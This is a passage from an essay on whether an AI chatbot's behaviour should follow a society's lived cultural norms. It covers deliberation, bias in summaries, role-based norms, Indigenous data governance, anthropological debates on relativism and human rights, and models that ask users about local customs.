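Bergman and colleagues paid each participant $150. At that rate, paying 44 people in each of 124 countries would cost about $820,000. It would be harder to find skilled moderators for nearly a thousand sessions in dozens of languages, and people to turn the transcripts into rules. And 44 people are far too few to show how opinion divides within a country.

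The political scientist James Fishkin describes a *trilemma* in which it is hard to include many people, give them equal influence and have them think carefully all at once. Language models could ease it by summarising what thousands of people say. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* proposes dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, then finding common ground at each table, among groups of ten tables, and finally among all 100. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, whereas a single statement that only had to win the approval of all 1,000 people at once might be short and bland.

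Weinberg also thinks current summaries overstate agreement, drop uncommon views and tend to adopt the framing of majority-language speakers. In one of his hypothetical cases, a state collects 15,000 responses about healthcare in three languages. The Spanish responses stress undocumented residents' access to care, but the summary lists them under "access and affordability". Nobody notices, because nobody can read all the responses. CultureBank's summariser would probably have put them under a similarly general heading.

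The Habermas Machine's treatment of minority views shows that a summary doesn't have to work this way, at least when five people can read it and object. Weinberg wants larger projects to show participants how the software classified their contributions and let them flag mistakes. He would also bar any tool that fails independent tests of whether it preserves rare and dissenting views as well as human summarisers do.

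Chwalisz and colleagues raise a different problem, which better software wouldn't solve. When a facilitator gives the transcripts to a language model and presents the result to the group as "what you said", practitioners describe it as a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work. They prefer a draft that the group revises together. The main concern is keeping citizens in practice at deliberating, which isn't an AI developer's job. But the problem also affects developers, because if a model does the weighing and the participants only approve the result, the dataset will record the model's judgement as theirs.

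## Whether lived norms are the right standard for an AI

Even if a developer recorded all of a society's lived norms without error, they would still have to decide whether a model should follow them.

### From what people do to what a model should do

Imagine a second town with a permit office, where nearly every applicant slips the clerk a banknote and many of them hate doing it. An applicant asks a chatbot to help with her application. The chatbot follows local norms, so it tells her how much to put in the file. The objection runs as follows:

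1. Most people in the town pay, and expect one another to pay.
2. Many of those who pay think it is wrong and would be glad if it stopped.
3. If the people who keep a practice going can themselves reject it, the practice being common doesn't show that anyone ought to follow it.
4. So a complete record of what the town does can't tell a developer how the chatbot ought to behave.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that statements about what is don't by themselves imply what ought to be.

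The best reply is that bribery may not be a lived norm. A norm counts as lived only if people expect disapproval for breaking it, and an applicant who refuses to pay a bribe probably faces delay from the clerk rather than disapproval from neighbours. A developer who applied the definition strictly would therefore exclude bribery. But caste deference in 1940s Rampura does meet the definition, since people expected it of Ramanma, the bonded servant, and he would presumably have suffered for refusing.

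The developer could instead use only the norms that their followers endorse. That is an improvement, but it makes endorsement the standard instead of practice. A norm can also lead people to endorse it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which argues against making people's preferences the target for AI, cites Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's point that preferences adapt to what is available. For example, a man who has never been allowed sandals may say he doesn't want any.

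The problem may be smaller for ordinary etiquette. In the survey by Borah and colleagues, respondents in Brazil and India followed personal preference in their own conduct more than they thought appropriate, and Americans and South Africans followed it less than they thought appropriate, but the gap between conduct and judgment was modest overall.

Three of the six models in the study chose the custom over the preference more often than people did. On average, the models were also more likely to favor the preference in Western and Latin American settings than in South Asian, East Asian or Middle Eastern ones. Most of these models were small, so current models may behave differently. But a developer who tells a model to respect local norms could end up with a chatbot that expects Indian users to follow custom more often than Canadian users.

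### Norms that belong to a role

In many families a nephew may not call his uncle by his first name. Someone could object to using this rule for a chatbot on these grounds:

1. The rule binds the nephew because of his place in the family.
2. A chatbot has no place in the family.
3. So the rule doesn't say how a chatbot should address the uncle.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, give a broader version of the argument. They think what people owe one another depends on how far their relationship involves care, exchange, authority or sex. In one of their examples, a user tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed, and it replies that it can't discuss his personal life and that he should look for help elsewhere. That reply would be a serious fault in a mental health app but could be a sensible limit for a maths tutor.

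They add that an AI differs from any human in the same role. It doesn't get tired and probably has no experiences, so a rule against ringing people late at night doesn't obviously apply to messaging a chatbot. A company also shapes what the chatbot says, whereas a person such as a nephew usually speaks for himself.

In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) sorted norms by whether they apply between people, between a person and an AI, or both. They classed a Singaporean rule about addressing the eldest in the household politely as applying between people, and a Canadian rule against raising someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited as applying to both. They note that existing datasets mainly contain norms between people, so even a flawless version of those datasets would consist largely of rules for people rather than for an AI.

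The best reply is that a chatbot often can't avoid choosing how to address someone. German has a familiar and a formal word for "you", and a chatbot writing German has to pick one. How people address one another is the obvious place to start, especially since people already bring their usual habits of politeness to conversations with machines, as Earp and colleagues point out. The nephew's rule is therefore some evidence that the uncle would dislike a chatbot using his first name, though asking uncles would provide better evidence.

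*Beyond Preferences* proposes that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant instead of "human normativity writ large". A good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, leaves hard choices to that person, and may refuse to harm others. This at least identifies the right role, but ideals of service vary between societies too. In Ramanma's village, for example, a good servant kept his head near the ground. The paper leaves society to settle the ideal collectively, so the developer still needs to know whose ideal to use.

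### Accuracy and authority

A third objection would hold even if every norm in the record were harmless and plainly applied to chatbots:

1. A developer who turns a group's norms into a model's standard is deciding, in that group's name, how the model will treat its members.
2. People have a claim to take part in such decisions and to contest them.
3. A description gathered without asking them gives them no way to do either, even if every word is true.
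4. So accuracy alone doesn't entitle the developer to use the description as a standard.

Indigenous peoples have pressed this point furthest. According to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, researchers drafted the principles at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018. They were responding to a movement for open data that promoted sharing while ignoring history and differences in power. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, explain the four parts:

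- *Collective benefit*: the data should help the people concerned.
- *Authority to control*: those people set the rules for governing the data, and take part in decisions about data that others hold.
- *Responsibility*: users of the data build respectful relationships with the people and help them develop their own capacity to use it.
- *Ethics*: the people themselves assess the benefits, the harms and possible future uses.

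The principles cover information that outsiders have collected about a people, including its customs and stories, so they would also cover a statement of its norms scraped from a web page.

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots' health advice for imaginary patients from six cultures, including Māori. A language model extracted 19 Māori norms from a health profile published by Mosaica, the publisher of the Cultural Atlas, and the researchers checked by hand that it hadn't invented any. This checked accuracy, but the procedure has no step at which Māori people decide whether they want their health customs used to test commercial chatbots, although a Māori data network's work was one of the foundations of CARE.

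Accuracy can even make the wrong worse, because a precise account of a secret rite is a more serious breach than a garbled one. Carroll and colleagues quote a policy from the Smithsonian Institution, the American museum group, that recognises that some material belongs to particular clans or may harm a community if outsiders see it.

The main difficulty with extending CARE is finding someone to exercise control. Indigenous peoples have collective rights, which the United Nations affirmed in 2007, and many have governing bodies. But nobody can consent on behalf of everyone in Taiwan who buys presents. The UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* presents the emphasis on benefit, responsibility and control as relevant to other research too, but in Rampura the headman would probably have exercised that control. Englund (2016), in *Human rights*, describes a similar problem in Malawi, where activists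 who translated human rights into local languages condescended to people more than they consulted them.

A developer can still publish the norm statements with their sources and let individuals contest them, without appointing a spokesman. The objection is also weaker if the model only reports the norms.

### The case for lived norms

Lived norms often contain practical knowledge that nobody has written down. The Trobrianders, for example, had an unspoken rule against accusing a discreet couple in public. A chatbot that followed the islanders' professed rule, or a general ideal of openness, might have made the kind of accusation that drove Kima'i to suicide. People work out such rules by living together for a long time, and a policy team that overrides one may not know what harm the rule prevented.

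Someone also has to choose what replaces lived norms. *Beyond Preferences* warns that trying to build one AI to serve all of humanity's preferences would more likely produce "a tyranny of creator values". A panel's considered judgements have a better claim to be the standard than a developer's private ideals, but a few hundred people would still be deciding for millions who took no part in the discussion.

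Anthropologists argued over much the same worry when the United Nations was preparing its Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), written by Melville Herskovits, asked how such a declaration could apply to everyone and not merely express the values of Western Europe and America. It offered three principles: people develop through their culture, so respecting individuals means respecting cultures; nobody has found a scientific technique for ranking cultures; and values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration based on one culture's moral code applies less well to mankind as a whole.

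Herskovits was thinking of colonial rule, in which Europeans and Americans had used a belief in their own superiority to justify exploiting other peoples and taking away control of their affairs. A California company that corrects other societies' norms through a chatbot can be compared to those colonial powers, though a chatbot is far less coercive than an army.

The second principle doesn't support as much as Herskovits wanted. Even if nobody can rank cultures scientifically, the claim that everyone ought to respect them all is itself a value judgement that needs a defence. Herskovits also pointed out in the statement that slave-owners wrote the American Declaration of Independence, in a country where slavery was "a part of the recognized social order". He was criticising Western hypocrisy, but the example is awkward for his argument because an AI that took its standard from that social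 order would have helped to return runaway slaves.

Herskovits's answer to oppressive governments was to appeal to deeper values within the same culture. This can work, but it offers little to someone whose neighbours see no conflict between those values and how they treat her.

*Cultural Relativism 2.0* (2008) lists several scholars who consider relativism bankrupt or seriously flawed. It also describes a crude version common among students, who ask who we are to say that Aztec human sacrifice was wrong. Englund thinks Herskovits deserves more credit because he also stressed what cultures have in common. Englund recalls Max Gluckman, an anthropologist born in South Africa, remarking that a scholar in Cambridge could safely emphasise the differences between cultures. Liberals in South Africa couldn't, because segregationists treated the people they called different as inferior. Deferring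 to cultural differences can therefore help the powerful as well as restrain them.

In June 1999 the Association's members adopted a very different text, the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights*. It recognises that people and groups have a right to realise their "capacity for culture", which includes changing how they live, so long as they don't diminish the same capacity in others. Under the Declaration, the Association has a duty to protest when a culture denies this right to its own members. The Universal Declaration, which Herskovits had criticised in advance, became the baseline. The Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* confirmed this position and added that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation of rights on another.

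A developer could borrow that structure by accepting lived norms by default, within a limit. The taboo on giving clocks is well within the limit, but the rule that kept Ramanma off the main street is outside it, even if most of the village approved. Many cases fall in between, such as a marriage that a daughter accepts reluctantly to please her parents, and "capacity for culture" is too vague to settle them. The developer would still have to judge those cases, but that is much less work than writing everyone's norms from scratch.

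### A model that asks

Another approach is to build a model that detects when it lacks information about local norms and asks for it. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, argue for this because cultures are too numerous and change too quickly for any dataset to cover. They want a model to have *variational awareness*, a rough estimate of how much practices differ. The system built around it should also explain its assumptions and get the missing information from the user with as few questions as possible.

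They measure variational awareness with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If a model gives each possible answer *i* a probability *p*ᵢ, its entropy is

−Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it is evenly split between two answers. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right, so a model asked which side people drive on, with no country named, should have an entropy of about 0.92. Once the question names a country, entropy should fall towards 0. In a demonstration with 25 questions about five countries, a small and now very old Llama model became more certain in only 24% of cases for Iran and 48% for India and the United States.

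The measure suits driving because everyone in a country keeps to the same side. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly discuss facts, and norms can behave differently. Suppose 1% of people worldwide would mind being given a clock, but 20% of people in Taiwan would. A well-informed model should become less certain when the country is given as Taiwan. Its entropy should rise from 0.08 to 0.72 bits, but the measure would count that rise as a failure.

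More recent models also seem likely to miss occasions when they should ask. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four models with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 everyday scenes. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, put the differences between societies at 43% to 49% of their measured size. They were better at telling which societies object to kissing and flirting than which object to talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more openly about vulgar behaviour. Such a model would be least likely to ask about the ordinary conduct that people seldom write about.

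*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when told to look for ambiguity, but rarely ask for clarification when given only the question. Adding retrieved passages made them even less likely to ask. A developer who supplies norms from the web might therefore make the model less likely to check them with the user.

The model also has to apply the norms it is given. When Varadarajan and colleagues told GPT-5.2 which norms each imaginary patient followed or avoided, its health advice suited only about 36% of them. It did much worse on norms the patient followed (22%) than on those the patient avoided (51%). These scores are probably too harsh, since good advice about a rash needn't mention every custom a patient keeps. GPT-5.2 also wrote the checklists and graded the answers.

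*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) reports more encouraging results. In a simulated environment, models with a memory learned norms over repeated interactions and applied them in new social settings, which is closer to how people learn unwritten rules. But a model that learned this way at Rampura's tea stalls would learn to discriminate against Harijans by handing them a plastic cup.

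Even a model that asked good questions would need instructions about whom to ask, because the user is there to answer but the other people affected usually aren't. It would also need instructions about which norms apply to it, and which it should refuse to follow however well the user explains them. For example, if it asked the applicant at the second permit office about local practice, she might truthfully reply that everybody pays. The model would still need instructions about whether to help her pay.
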